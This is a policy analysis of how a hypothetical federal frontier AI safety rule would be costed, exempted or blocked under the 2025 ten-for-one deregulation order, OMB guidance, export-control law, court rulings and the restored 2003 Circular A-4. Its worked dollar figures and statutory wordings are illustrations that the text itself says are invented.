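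An agency measures a rule's cost against a baseline, counting only what the rule adds to what companies would otherwise spend. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious safety incidents. The European Union also imposes obligations for general-purpose models. Six companies agreed to outside audits in the September 2026 accord with the White House. A federal rule that required the same work would add little cost for developers that already do it.

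Clark allows for similar effects when an agency matches its rules to international standards. Such a rule may need offsets if it raises costs for Americans, but he notes that consistent standards may also help companies operate more efficiently, and that agencies may be able to include those gains in their estimates.

How much of the compliance cost an agency could leave out depends on how firm the existing commitments are. A state law in force is a strong reason to exclude a cost. A voluntary promise is a weaker one, because a company under competitive pressure may drop it, and the fear of that is one of the main reasons for wanting a binding rule. If the agency assumed that developers would keep their promises, it would estimate a low cost for its rule, but also small benefits in the ordinary benefit analysis. If it assumed they would not, the rule would have larger benefits and need larger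 offsets.

If Congress ordered the rule, the agency would have to use conditions before the statute as its baseline, but those conditions would still include existing state laws and company practices.

*A sunset.* A five-year limit would reduce the cost of the audit rule by 71 percent. At a 7 percent discount rate, five years of a constant cost are worth about 4.1 times the yearly amount:

$163 million × 4.1 ≈ $0.67 billion

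The agency would have to overcome OIRA's presumption that rules are permanent. An expiry date in the text would be good evidence that the rule was temporary, and the speed of change in AI would be a sensible reason to include one. But OIRA might doubt that the rule would expire, especially if the agency said it intended to review and extend it.

A renewal could also go uncounted, because Clark compares regularly renewed programs with their previous versions. The agency might offset five years of costs in 2027 and then extend the audit rule indefinitely without offsetting the later years. OIRA could prevent this. The more certain a renewal is, the weaker the case for treating the original rule as temporary, and if the rule was going to lapse, its renewal should count as a new cost.

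*Forgone innovation.* The estimated cost of the release-delay rule depends more on whether it includes the surplus lost by delaying AI models than on any other accounting choice. Suppose the rule also cost developers and the government $50 million a year in staff and computing. Counting only these expenses would reduce the present value of the rule's cost from more than $23 billion to about $580 million.

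Clark's memorandum does not mention delayed AI models, but its reasoning favors counting the delay as a cost. He expects agencies to use the same conventions for costs and savings, so an agency that can claim buyers' and sellers' gains when it removes a barrier should count their losses when it creates one. The airport policy is also a partial precedent, since its savings come from shorter waits. But passengers lose the time they spend in a security line, while people waiting for a better AI model can keep using the old one, so the loss from a delayed model is smaller and harder to measure.

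Three measurement problems would affect the result. First, sales that one company lost during the delay might go to another. An American competitor's gain would offset part of the first company's loss, but profits that moved to a foreign developer would count as a loss because the 2003 edition of Circular A-4 focuses on effects within the United States. Second, the gain from a new model is its improvement over models already on the market, which is worth much less than the new model's total revenue. Third, the length of the extra delay is hard to measure because many developers test their models before release anyway.

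An agency could decline to put a dollar value on these effects, but OIRA would then decide how much weight to give them. An agency that believed the loss was small would probably do better to publish a low estimate and explain its reasoning.

A federal rule can sometimes override, or preempt, state requirements on the same subject, which might save companies more than the federal rule costs them. In the example, developers would have done $120 million of the required work anyway, so the federal rule adds $80 million a year. If it also ended $140 million a year in state requirements without replacing them, total costs would fall by $60 million a year, or about $0.70 billion in present value with a 2027 start. The rule would then count as a deregulatory action, and the agency would not have to find ten to offset it.

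OIRA does not appear to have scored an AI rule that overrides state laws. Clark's guidance directly covers only the opposite case, in which a federal agency waives preemption so that a state can regulate. OIRA decides case by case whether such a waiver is regulatory or deregulatory. That suggests OIRA considers the cost of state regulation relevant, but it does not show that a rule overriding state laws would earn a credit.

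The agency would need authority from Congress to override state laws, which a statute that only lets it collect information might not provide. It would also need evidence of what the state laws cost. The $140 million in the example is invented and works out to more than $9 million a year for each of 15 companies. Laws that states have not yet passed would be even harder to count.

Overlap between state and federal requirements also limits the savings from preemption. If a state requires an annual audit and a federal rule replaces it with the same audit, developers still pay for the audit and save nothing. The federal rule would add no costs and remove none, so it would need no offset and earn no credit. Preemption saves money when it ends requirements that the federal rule does not repeat, or when one national rule replaces several inconsistent ones.

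OIRA could also split the rule in two if it thought the new requirements and the preemption did not belong together. A federal audit and the preemption of the state audits it replaces would naturally belong in one rule. But if the agency added a broad ban on state AI laws to a narrow reporting requirement, OIRA would have good reason to treat the reporting requirement as a regulatory action that needs its own ten offsets and the ban as a separate saving.

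## Could an exemption, a waiver or an act of Congress free the rule from offsets?

A frontier AI rule could be freed from the offset requirement, but the most reliable ways to do this work only if the White House wants the rule. Without that support, an agency that took ordinary public comment would probably still need ten deregulatory actions and the full savings. If Congress ordered the agency to regulate, the agency could issue the rule on time, but it would still have to provide the offsets afterwards unless the statute removed that requirement.

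OIRA has not published a decision on exempting a rule of this kind, so these conclusions are inferences from the order, Clark's memorandum and how Commerce has labeled its export rules. Exemptions seem to be common, since CEI found that many of the most expensive recent rules fell outside the budget. An agency that wants an exemption asks OIRA before submitting the rule for review.

### Rules about security

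Section 5 of *Executive Order 14192* (2025) exempts several kinds of regulation, including those concerning military, national security, homeland security or foreign affairs functions. BIS argued in 2024 that its reporting proposal would serve the national defense, so on the order's wording alone the proposal might have needed no offsets.

Clark considerably narrowed the exclusions for national and homeland security. Under Question 7 of his memorandum, a binding rule is excluded only if the agency's benefit-cost analysis shows that improved national or homeland security is the rule's primary direct benefit, and if the agency and OIRA agree that the rule qualifies for the good cause exception to public notice and comment.

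The benefit test is a rare case in which a rule's benefits affect its treatment under the budget, though only the kind of benefit matters, not its size. A frontier AI rule's chances of passing the test would depend on which harms it addressed.

| Requirement on developers | Main harm it addresses | Is security the primary direct benefit? (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Foreign governments or criminals obtaining the model | Yes |
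| Test for help with weapons or cyberattacks | Attacks on people or infrastructure | Probably |
| Report serious accidents | Anything from service failures to loss of control over a model | Unclear |
| Test for fraud or harm to children | Harm to consumers | No |

The word "primary" would make a broad rule harder to exempt. An agency that added consumer protections to a rule on weight security would weaken its claim that the whole rule was about security. It could put the consumer provisions in a separate rule, but that rule would need ten deregulatory actions of its own.

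Question 7 does not narrow the exclusions for military and foreign affairs functions. A safety rule for commercial AI developers would be hard to describe as either. An exclusion would be easier to justify for a rule that covered only models the armed forces operate, or one that carried out an international agreement on testing. The order also excludes rules on an agency's own organization, management and personnel. That exclusion could cover instructions on how officials use AI, but not duties for the companies that build it.

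### The problem with public comment

Most AI rules issued on security grounds would have more difficulty with the good cause test. An agency can use the exception only if notice and comment are impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. If it has already taken and answered comments on a proposal, it can hardly argue that doing so was impracticable. A frontier AI rule made through notice and comment therefore appears to fail the test, however strong its security case. The 2024 reporting proposal has this problem, because BIS took comments on it for a month.

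Clark says that a rule has to "qualify" for the exception, but not that the agency has to use it. OIRA could therefore agree that a rule was urgent enough to skip comment even if the agency chose to hold a short comment period. That is a generous interpretation, but only OIRA's opinion would matter, because outsiders can't enforce the memorandum.

Otherwise the agency would have to skip comment and defend that decision. "Unnecessary" mostly covers minor technical changes, so it would not fit a new regime for AI developers. "Impracticable" would fit a sudden threat that left no time for the usual process. "Contrary to the public interest" can apply when advance notice would cause harm. A rule that delays releases might be an example, because developers given notice could rush their models out before it took effect.

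Courts interpret the exception narrowly. They can strike down a rule that relied on it without adequate grounds, and they are skeptical of urgency caused by the agency's own delay. It would be awkward for Commerce to claim in 2027 that it lacked time to act on a subject it first proposed to regulate in 2024. The Defense Production Act, on which BIS based that proposal, also requires a comment period of at least 30 days. Officials can postpone that requirement only for a temporary rule, in urgent and compelling circumstances.

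An interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency considers comments, is the usual compromise. Under Question 13, significant interim rules generally need offsets, so issuing a rule in this form does not by itself exempt it. But if OIRA agreed that an interim rule passed both security tests, the exemption could carry over to the final rule, because Clark measures the final version only against the interim one. Suppose the audit and security rule from the previous section took effect in 2027 as an exempt interim rule costing $200 million a year. If the agency made it final without changes, it would need no offsets. If the final version added $20 million a year from 2028, the agency would need ten deregulatory actions and about $218 million in savings, compared with $2.33 billion for the original rule.

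The test for exempting guidance is easier. Its primary direct benefit must still be security, but the agency and OIRA only have to agree that applying the order would be impracticable or contrary to the public interest. CISA could therefore get an exemption more easily for a voluntary testing guide than for a binding rule with the same purpose, even if it consulted the public on both.

### How Commerce labels its export rules

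BIS issues binding rules on AI hardware, and two of them show how it has avoided offsets in practice.

BIS's Entity List names foreign organizations that Americans generally need a license to supply. In September 2025, BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed ones. According to BIS's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the change would bring 245 more license applications and 35 more appeals a year. By BIS's standard estimates, those would take about 645 hours, not counting the time exporters would spend finding out who owns their customers. BIS wrote that the rule was not a regulatory action under the order because it was not significant. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) reports that BIS later suspended the rule during trade talks with China and moved the effective date to November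 10, 2026.

A rule found not to be significant needs no exemption. That finding would be a simple solution for a small reporting rule on frontier AI, but the government classified the 2024 proposal as significant, and a first federal safety rule for AI developers would almost certainly raise the kind of novel policy issues that make a rule significant. OIRA makes the decision, though, and could decide differently if it were sympathetic to the rule.

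BIS took another approach in January 2026, when it relaxed its policy on exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200. It now considers each license application on its merits instead of presuming that it will deny it. In *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS acknowledged that the rule was significant but declared it exempt from the order because "its primary direct benefit is to improve national security".

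That phrase comes from Clark's benefit test and does not appear in the order. BIS's statement on the order does not mention the good cause test. BIS skipped public comment on a different ground, section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts export controls from the notice-and-comment requirement. OIRA may have accepted this as equivalent to good cause, since the law does not require comments in either case, or it may have applied only the benefit test. Either way, BIS obtained the exclusion more easily than a literal reading of Question 7 would suggest. One rule is weak evidence of what OIRA would accept from another agency, or from BIS on another subject.

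The exemption may also have deprived Commerce of savings it could have used, since a rule outside the budget presumably earns no credit within it. The January rule opened a market that BIS had largely closed, so Commerce might otherwise have claimed it as an enabling rule and counted part of the chipmakers' gains as savings. The department had no recorded savings for fiscal 2025.

In November 2026, BIS again issued a rule before taking comments, this time restricting remote access to advanced chips. The BIS (2026) announcement credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule and describes it as a national security measure. The public can comment until January 19, 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

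### Could a frontier AI rule use export-control law?

Export-control law would suit only part of a frontier AI rule. The 2018 act lets BIS regulate exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within them, but not sales between Americans. When gun owners complained about a 2024 rule on firearms exports, the bureau replied in *Revision of Firearms License Requirements* (2025) that it "does not regulate the domestic sale or use of firearms". Likewise, BIS could not use this authority to make a company test an AI model before releasing it to American customers.

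The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could regulate the export of model weights, as it did in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes how that rule gave destinations access to the most advanced American models if they accepted certain security measures. BIS has since rescinded the rule, but the statute behind it has not changed. Section 1758 of that statute also authorizes controls on "emerging and foundational technologies". BIS sent the White House an interim final rule under that section on June 4, 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026).

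License conditions could impose some of the same requirements as a safety rule. Under the January 2026 chip rule, an independent American laboratory with no financial interest in any party to the sale must confirm the chips' performance before they leave the country. BIS could similarly require an independent security audit before a developer stored its weights in a foreign data center. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, so licensing would also affect what many AI laboratories share with their own foreign staff.

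BIS can also control the chips that foreign developers use. The November rule requires a license if a supplier knows that a data center will provide a company based in China or another restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. That equals about 570 chips at the upper limit of the January rule. The restriction also covers data center customers that train or provide models for such companies, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The November rule does not govern how American developers test their own models.

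Of the three hypothetical rules from the previous section, the audit and security rule would fit this authority best, at least for developers whose weights or technical data reach foreigners. The reporting rule would cover only companies that applied for licenses, so a developer that kept its weights in the United States and sold access over the internet might have nothing to report. A release delay would delay the export of a model's weights, but American customers could still use the model immediately. If BIS used licenses mainly to control domestic safety practices, a court might find that it had exceeded its authority.

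### Emergencies and very small costs

A rule that fails the security tests may still get relief under Question 36 if it deals with an emergency. Clark lists critical health, safety, financial and national security matters, and allows other compelling reasons. The agency usually gets more time but still has to provide all the offsets. If necessary, it can move the costs and the ten repeals to the next fiscal year.

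The length of the delay depends on when in the fiscal year the agency issues the emergency rule. If it issued the rule in September 2027, the last month of fiscal 2027, it could move the offsets into fiscal 2028 and would have about a year to find them. If it issued the rule in October 2027, it could move them into fiscal 2029 and would have almost two years.

An emergency rule that addressed a security threat might get a full exemption, because the urgency would also support a finding of good cause. If tests showed that a model due for release in two weeks could help attackers shut down water systems, an emergency rule to hold the model back would have a good chance of meeting both requirements. If the danger was instead that the model would give patients harmful medical advice, the agency could expect only a postponement of the offsets.

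Even a short-lived emergency rule would need offsets if they were only postponed. If OIRA accepted the rule as temporary, a six-month rule that cost developers $100 million in 2027 would require ten deregulatory actions and about $76 million in savings. The rule might expire before the offsets were due.

Question 36 also allows exemptions for rules with minimal costs. Clark's example is a rule that is significant only because it raises novel issues, and that costs $50,000 in present value spread over many people or companies. From 2027, that would be about $4,300 a year. At $150 an hour, it would pay for fewer than 30 hours of work a year, or about two hours for each of 15 developers. At the same hourly rate, the 2024 proposal would cost about 175 times Clark's figure, and 15 companies are not many. The $50,000 is an illustration, not a ceiling, but an official would have to read the exemption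 generously to apply it to a rule that costs so much more.

The order itself is more favorable to such a rule. Under Section 5(c), the OMB director "shall exempt" regulations that impose minimal costs or burdens on the private sector, whereas under Question 36 OIRA "may" exempt them. The order also refers only to private costs, while the accounting normally includes government spending. In the previous section's reporting rule, the companies' share of the cost was $750,000, or $50,000 a year each. The order does not define "minimal," and a willing director could reasonably apply it to that amount for businesses that spend billions of dollars on computing.

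### Permission from the White House

The OMB director can let a rule through in several ways, and they do not remove the same obligations.

| Decision | Provision | Effect on a frontier AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Director approves, in writing and in advance, a rule missing from the agenda | Section 4(c) | Agency can issue the rule without waiting for the next agenda; offsets still apply |
| Director approves, in writing, a rule that exceeds the agency's cost allowance | Section 4(d) | Cost no longer blocks the rule; ten repeals still apply |
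| Director exempts the rule or its category | Section 5(c) | The order no longer applies to it |
| Chief of Staff or Deputy Chief of Staff for Policy requests an exemption | Section 5(c) | Director must grant it |

The exemption is the broadest of these because the order excludes exempt rules from its definition of "regulation", on which all its other requirements depend. Executive Order 12866 would still apply, so the agency would have to weigh the rule's benefits and costs and send it to OIRA.

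Trump's 2017 order let the director exempt categories of regulation but gave the president's staff no formal role. Under the 2025 order, the director must grant an exemption if either of the two White House aides requests one. The order sets no criteria for these requests and does not require the aides to give reasons or publish them. They could request an exemption for a single rule or for a whole category, such as all regulations on the security of advanced AI models.

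This exemption makes the offset requirement easy to remove for a rule the president's staff supports. If the White House wanted binding AI rules after a serious incident, it could lift the requirement in a day, while an agency might need months or years to finish ten repeals. An agency whose proposal the staff opposed or had no interest in would have to find the offsets or persuade OIRA that a narrower exemption applied.

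Giving the rule to an independent commission would not avoid the order. Clark's memorandum covers bodies such as the FTC and the FCC, which the 2017 order did not bind. The main exception is for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, and the Fed has no role in AI safety.

### When Congress orders a rule

An act of Congress would make a frontier AI rule much harder for the White House to stop, but the usual statutory mandate only postpones the offsets. Under Question 6, a rule is "statutorily required" only if Congress has explicitly required it and set an explicit timeframe. Clark's example is a statute directing an agency to issue nutrition labeling requirements within ten years.

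The wordings below are invented, and small differences between them change the result.

| Statutory wording | Explicit requirement to make a rule? | Explicit timeframe for the rule? | Statutorily required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Secretary shall, within 18 months of enactment, issue a final rule requiring covered developers to undergo annual security audits." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The Secretary may issue such regulations as are necessary to reduce serious risks from advanced AI models." | No | No | No |
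| "The Secretary shall issue regulations requiring covered developers to undergo annual security audits." | Yes | No | No |
| "The Secretary shall report to Congress within 18 months on whether regulations are needed." | No | No, only for the report | No |

Suppose Congress enacted the first wording in January 2027 and assigned the rule to Commerce, which would have until July 2028 to issue it. If Commerce still had no savings by then, Question 36 would let it issue the rule on time, but it would still have to find the offsets "as soon as practicable", for which Clark sets no date. Commerce would measure costs against conditions before the statute, so it would have to offset the cost of everything Congress had required. For audits costing $200 million a year from 2028, it would need ten deregulatory actions and about $2.18 billion in savings.

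Under the second wording, Commerce would be allowed but not required to regulate. Unless another exemption applied, it would need offsets by the end of the fiscal year in which it issued the rule, and it would have to stay within its cost allowance or get the director's written approval. Officials who expected the director to refuse might never draft the rule, which would be legal.

Question 36 applies to an "imminent" deadline, so an agency that finished its work a year early might get no leniency, which gives it a reason to wait. The leniency may not extend to discretionary provisions either. If Commerce added a 30-day government test before each release, costing $2 billion a year, it might have to find about $21.8 billion in savings for that provision before proceeding. OIRA could also treat the test as a separate regulatory action that needed another ten repeals.

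The level of detail in the statute would therefore matter. If Congress required "annual audits by an independent firm", an annual audit would clearly be part of the mandate, but if it required "appropriate audits", OIRA could argue that a yearly schedule was the agency's own choice. However, a detailed statute is harder to adapt as AI models change, and supporters of a rule might reasonably accept some offsets in return for flexibility.

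A court can also set a deadline. Question 6 covers deadlines in binding court orders, settlements and consent decrees. But someone would first have to sue over an existing duty to regulate, and no current federal statute clearly imposes one for frontier AI. If Congress created such a duty and the agency missed the statutory deadline, a court-ordered deadline would give the agency the same leniency on timing as the statutory one.

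### What Congress could write to remove the offsets

Congress could remove the requirement with one sentence in a statute, which a president's order can't override. A suitable clause might be: "No requirement to repeal other regulations, or to offset costs, shall apply to a rule under this section, including under Executive Order 14192 or any successor." If the clause named only the 2025 order, a future president could issue a new one under a different number. The clause should also forbid OMB to count the rule's cost against the agency's allowance. Otherwise the agency might have to give up other rules to stay within it.

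A statute that only orders an agency to issue an AI rule would overcome the order's cost allowance but not its ten-repeal requirement. The cost allowance does not stop a rule that is "required by law", but the repeal requirement applies unless it is "prohibited by law". A statute can require an AI rule without prohibiting the agency from repealing ten others.

An instruction from Congress to ignore costs would not be enough either. Some statutes forbid an agency to consider cost when it sets a standard, as the Clean Air Act does for national air quality standards. Under Question 21, the agency sets the standard as the statute requires but generally still has to offset the cost through repeals under other statutes. If Congress told Commerce to require whatever security would keep foreign spies from stealing model weights, regardless of expense, Commerce could have to offset a very large cost.

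Congress could instead bring the rule under the security exclusion by declaring that regulating advanced AI models is a national security function of the United States and exempting the rule from notice and comment, as the Export Control Reform Act does for export controls. OIRA might then follow the precedent of the January chip rule and accept that no offsets were due. This would be less certain than an explicit exemption, because OIRA could still apply Clark's good cause test strictly. The public would also lose its chance to comment before the rule took effect.

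A statute could also impose duties on developers directly, without an agency rule, as California's SB 53 does. The order binds agencies, not Congress, so the duties would need no offsets. If a federal agency later issued significant guidance to explain the duties, the guidance might need offsets for any costs it added. The disadvantage of setting duties by statute is that Congress would have to amend the law whenever changes in the technology made it outdated.

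Congress could use an annual spending bill to bar OMB from spending money on applying the order to AI rules. Such a provision would normally last only as long as the funding, so its supporters would have to get it passed again each year.

### What a court could enforce

Section 8 of the order says that it does not impair agencies' statutory authority and that officials must carry it out consistently with the law. These limits matter most when a statute requires an agency to act, because the agency may not use a lack of ten repeals as a reason to miss a statutory deadline. If a statute only permits action, the agency is usually free to do nothing, and the president has wide influence over that choice. The Defense Production Act and the Export Control Reform Act both permit the government to act on AI but do not require it to regulate the safety of AI models. Under present law, the order therefore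 applies with nearly full force to a frontier AI rule that doesn't qualify for an exemption.

The order and Clark's memorandum both state that they create no enforceable rights. A developer therefore could not ask a court to cancel an AI safety rule because the agency had failed to offset it, and supporters of a rule could not sue to obtain an exemption. Supporters could sue over a missed statutory deadline. They might also argue that an agency acted unlawfully if it rejected a rule for lack of offsets, because its statute did not mention offsets as a factor. The court in Public Citizen v. Trump did not decide whether that argument is sound.

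Developers could challenge the agency's use of the good cause exception, because the good cause requirement is statutory. An agency that skipped public comment to qualify for the security exclusion would therefore risk having a court strike down the whole rule. If it took comments but then failed to find enough offsets, it would answer only to the White House.

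## Which other 2025 changes to White House review would affect the rule?

In 2025 the White House also changed which agencies must send it their rules, how agencies estimate benefits, which rules it treats as unlawful, and how quickly agencies can repeal them. These changes apply even to rules that don't need offsets, so exempting a frontier AI rule from the ten-for-one order would not by itself exempt it from them.

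### Commissions under White House review

Congress set up the FTC, the FCC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, as independent commissions. Until 2025 they listed their planned rules in the Unified Agenda but did not have to submit drafts to OIRA. A commission with the legal power to issue a frontier AI rule could therefore have done so even if the White House opposed it.

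On February 18, 2025, Trump extended White House review under Executive Order 12866 to independent commissions, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy, through Executive Order 14215, "Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies". *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (Clark, 2025), published on April 17, directed the commissions to comply fully by April 21.

If the FTC wanted to issue the audit and security rule from the earlier examples, it would first ask OIRA whether the rule was significant, and OIRA would normally reply within ten business days. OIRA would then have up to 90 days to review the proposal and up to 90 more to review the final version. White House offices and other agencies would check the draft against the president's priorities, and the FTC could not publish it until OIRA had finished. The commissioners would still vote, but Clark recommends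 that they adopt any changes from the review in one concluding vote, after the White House has settled the text.

The public would also see less of the debate over the rule. Commerce might once have filed a public comment if it thought the rule would hurt American developers, but Clark expects agencies to raise such objections confidentially during the review. AI companies and advocacy groups can request meetings with OIRA, which publishes attendees' names and any documents they bring. OIRA releases the commission's original draft only on request and after the rule becomes public. A draft that never cleared review would therefore stay secret, making it even harder to prove that the White House had blocked it.

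The president can also dismiss commissioners who resist. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 in Trump v. Slaughter that Congress may not limit the president's power to remove members of the FTC. Trump had fired Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025, telling her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, according to Texas Public Radio's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The Court overruled Humphrey's Executor, a 1935 decision that let Congress restrict removal to cases of inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

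The ruling directly covers only the FTC. But the Court reasoned that anyone who exercises executive power must answer to the president, so he can probably now fire members of dozens of similar bodies at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The main exception is the Federal Reserve, whose governors kept their protection against being fired without cause in a separate decision the same day, *Trump v. Cook*.

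Slaughter also limits Congress's options for a new AI safety commission. The Court counted writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive powers. Congress could create a commission with those powers over AI developers, but it probably could not protect the members from dismissal. Congress might be able to protect the members of a body that only tested models and published the results, because the Court declined to define the outer limits of executive power.

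Congress could still make a commission harder for one party to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority vote. On a commission divided between the parties, a supermajority would need support from at least one member of the minority party. Either requirement would make it harder for a president's appointees to weaken an AI rule, and for a commission to adopt one quickly.

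The administration defends these changes on grounds of accountability. Clark argues in his memorandum that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that powerful officials should answer to someone voters elected. Review can also improve a rule, because OIRA's staff may notice costs or conflicts that a commission missed. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in Slaughter, called the decision "grievously wrong" and argued that it unsettled more than a century of practice. She and Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, both suggested that Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers if the commissions had not been independent.

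The effect on a frontier AI rule depends on who is president. A White House that wanted the rule could now push a reluctant commission to write it, while one that opposed it could stop it in review or replace the commissioners.

### The older manual for weighing benefits

The 2025 order also required OMB to withdraw the 2023 edition of Circular A-4 and reinstate the 2003 edition, which OMB did on February 12, 2025, in memorandum M-25-15. The 2023 edition had applied to proposed rules since March 2024 and to most final rules only since January 1, 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

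The regulatory budget does not count benefits, so the 2025 return to the 2003 edition of OMB's Circular A-4 matters mainly in the separate analysis under Executive Order 12866. The main benefit of a frontier AI rule may be a small reduction in the chance of an enormous loss, and the 2003 and 2023 editions handle such benefits differently.

*Discount rates.* The 2003 edition uses 7 percent, roughly the return on private investment, and 3 percent, roughly the rate at which consumers trade present for future spending. The 2023 edition dropped the 7 percent rate because of newer economic research and used 2 percent through 2079, with lower rates after that, according to National Law Review. The table gives the present value of preventing a $1 trillion loss.

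| When the loss would happen | At 7 percent (2003 edition) | At 3 percent (2003 edition) | At 2 percent (2023 edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 5 years | $713 billion | $863 billion | $906 billion |
| In 20 years | $258 billion | $554 billion | $673 billion |
| In 50 years | $34 billion | $228 billion | $372 billion |

Compared with the 2023 edition, even the 7 percent rate cuts the benefit of preventing a disaster by only about a fifth if the disaster is five years away, but by more than 90 percent if it is 50 years away. The change therefore weakens the case for an AI rule meant to prevent a disaster soon much less than it weakens the case for a climate rule whose benefits arrive over generations. The 2003 edition also lets agencies add a calculation at a lower rate for effects on future generations.

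*Uncertainty and risk aversion.* If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. People often pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, as they do when they buy fire insurance. Under the 2003 edition, agencies should generally assume that society is neutral toward risk and explain any departure from that assumption, so they would normally value removing this risk at $1 billion a year. The 2023 edition gave agencies more room to use certainty equivalents, the fixed sums that people would consider as good or bad as an uncertain outcome. If evidence showed that society would pay $2 billion a year to remove the risk, an agency could have used that figure.

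The 2003 edition also requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty when a rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year. The audit rule would cost $200 million a year, but its effects would exceed $1 billion if the agency claimed the rule would cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by more than 1 in 1,000. The agency would then need to estimate a range of probabilities for an event that has never happened, and would have to rely largely on expert judgment.

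The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 tells agencies to focus on costs and benefits to American citizens and residents and to report effects abroad separately (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2023). The 2023 edition was more willing to include global effects in the main totals. An engineered pandemic or an AI system that escaped its developer's control could harm people everywhere, so the domestic focus could leave most of the damage a frontier AI rule would prevent out of the main totals.

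Both editions allow break-even analysis, in which an agency that can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe calculates how much the rule would have to reduce that chance to be worth its cost. If the audit rule costs $200 million a year and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the rule breaks even by cutting the yearly risk by 1 in 5,000. If only $400 billion of the damage would fall on Americans, counting only that damage raises the required reduction to 1 in 2,000.

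Under Clark's April memorandum, an agency should also identify the market failure it wants to correct and try to measure its extent, which could be as difficult as any of these calculations. For frontier AI, the agency would have to show that developers underinvest in safety because other people would bear much of the harm, and then estimate how much they underinvest. Developers could cite their voluntary testing and the September accord as evidence that they underinvest only slightly.

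Supporters of the older manual say the 2023 edition was biased toward regulation. CPAC, a conservative advocacy organization, objected to counting global benefits against domestic costs and accused OMB of ignoring criticism from academics and the public. Opponents of the reversal object mainly to the higher discount rates, which make present costs more likely to outweigh future benefits, as EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* argues.

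Cordes (2026), one of the eight experts who reviewed the 2023 draft for OMB, takes a position between these two. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* concludes that a revision was justified but needed some caveats, which supports updating the manual without adopting everything in the 2023 edition. The domestic focus is reasonable because American companies and consumers bear most of a rule's costs, but it fits frontier AI poorly because Americans would also suffer from a disaster that began in, or spread through, other countries.

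### Rules without clear legal authority

Executive Order 14219, which Trump signed on February 19, 2025, directed agencies to identify existing rules that were unlawful or harmful and to work with OIRA on repealing or changing them. The targets include rules that rest on anything other than the best reading of a statute, rules on important matters without clear authority from Congress, and rules that significantly and unjustifiably impede technological innovation. The order also directed agencies to consider these factors when evaluating potential new rules. It exempts actions related to national security, so it might not apply to a rule aimed at the theft of model weights.

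The phrase "best reading" refers to a change in how courts interpret statutes. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 Chevron decision, a court generally had to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, even if the judges would have read it differently. The Court overruled Chevron in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), so judges now decide for themselves the single best meaning of a statute. They may give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive, but they may no longer defer to it just because the law is ambiguous.

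Congress can still give an agency discretion. If a statute lets an agency set "reasonable" security standards for advanced AI models, the best reading is that the agency has some freedom to decide what is reasonable. A judge then checks that the agency stayed within those limits and explained its decision. No current statute contains language like this, which is a difficulty for a frontier AI rule.

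An agency would instead have to rely on an old law written for other purposes, such as the Defense Production Act of 1950 or the FTC Act of 1914. Under Chevron, an agency could have argued that it was reasonable to read the general words of such a law as covering AI. It now has to persuade a judge that this is the correct reading. The FTC has already lost a similar argument, when a judge struck down its ban on non-compete clauses after concluding that the 1914 law did not authorize such a rule.

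Under a second legal test, the "major questions" doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to make decisions of vast economic and political significance (West Virginia v. EPA, 2022). The more a frontier AI rule required of developers, the more likely the doctrine would apply.

| Hypothetical rule | Most likely existing authority | Legal exposure (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting only | Defense Production Act | Moderate: the act allows the government to collect information, but developers could dispute whether it covers routine reports on commercial models |
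| Audits and security | Defense Production Act or the FTC's ban on unfair and deceptive practices | High: neither law mentions audits or security standards for AI |
| Release delays | None that clearly applies | Very high: the rule would also probably raise a major question |

Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing the President's Memorandum Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (M-25-28), told agencies how to apply these doctrines, drawn from ten Supreme Court decisions, when reviewing existing rules. Agencies had to send OIRA a one-page explanation for each rule they had flagged as potentially unlawful but had not marked for repeal. Clark also told them that the interest in repealing an unlawful rule would outweigh the public's reliance on it in nearly all cases. An AI developer that had spent heavily to comply with a security rule, or a customer that depended on the audits, could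 therefore expect its objections to carry little weight.

In SEC v. Jarkesy (2024), one of the ten cases, the Court held that the SEC could not impose civil fines for fraud through its own judges, because defendants were entitled to a jury. An AI rule that let an agency fine developers in-house might face a similar challenge, so its drafters would be safer sending penalty cases to federal court.

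OIRA applies the same doctrines when it reviews new rules. Under Clark's April guidance, it will consider major questions when deciding whether a rule is significant because it raises novel issues. Before 2025, an agency with a debatable legal theory could often issue its rule and let the courts decide. Now a White House official can object to that theory before the public has seen a draft.

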